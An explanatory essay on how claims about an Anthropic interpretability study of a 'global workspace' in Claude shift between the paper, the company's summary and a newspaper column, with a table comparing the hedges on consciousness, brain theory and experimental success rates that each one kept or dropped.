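Searching news text for "AI" or "ChatGPT" followed by a mental verb is simpler but produces different errors. It would count "AI needs a lot of electricity" if "needs" is on the list of verbs, although the sentence attributes no more of a mind to AI than "the car needs petrol" does to a car. It would also miss a phrase such as "on its mind", which contains no mental verb.

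### One finding from paper to press

Anthropic used that phrase on 6 July 2026, when it announced its study of a global workspace in Claude. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues distinguish the J-space, which is linked to words the model is disposed to say, from the rest of the model's processing. They describe this division as an "analogous functional distinction" to the one between conscious and unconscious processing in people. They are less cautious elsewhere. They state without qualification in the title that the representations form a global workspace, and in the introduction they promise "a window into a model's thought processes".

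Anthropic's own summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), goes further. It says that when a J-space pattern is active in Claude, "the word is on its mind", and that the method reveals "what Claude is thinking but not saying". The operational definition of these patterns comes later. The summary also claims that researchers can now distinguish decisions Claude made "deliberately" from those that happened automatically. This is a strong claim, given that Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space.

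Allen Au, a startup founder, described the study in a column for the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. He wrote that Claude has "a small thinking room inside it" that grew during training without anyone building it. The image conveys that the J-space is small and that nobody designed it, but it wrongly suggests that the J-space is a separate place.

| | Paper | Company summary | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
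| Conscious experience | "We take no position" | The experiments don't show that Claude has experiences | The findings don't show that Claude has feelings |
| Standing of the brain theory | "Not universally accepted" | "A prominent theory in neuroscience" | No mention of any dispute |
| Similarity to the brain | Many functional properties, but only some architectural ones | A similar role, with several differences listed | "Very similar to the mechanism" in the human brain |
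| Swapping one concept across several questions | Worked in 76 of 192 trials | One example in which every answer changed | The same example |

All three kept the warning about consciousness, unlike the 1958 newspaper reports that promised a conscious perceptron. But Au changed it, reporting that, according to Anthropic's researchers, the findings only show that Claude "reasons in discrete steps". That statement doesn't appear in the company's summary.

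The company's summary had already omitted two other qualifications, the success rate of the swaps and the disagreement over the theory, so a columnist who relied on it could not have passed them on. The summary did explain how Claude's workspace differs from the brain's, but Au left this out and wrote that the findings closely resemble the brain's mechanism, although the paper claims a resemblance mainly in function.

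Nobody has tested whether readers of the column formed different beliefs from readers of the paper. A single column shows how a claim about function can turn into one about mechanism, but not how often this happens. To estimate the frequency, researchers would have to compare many articles with the papers behind them, claim by claim. Counting mental words would not be enough, because the column's sentence about the brain's mechanism doesn't contain any.
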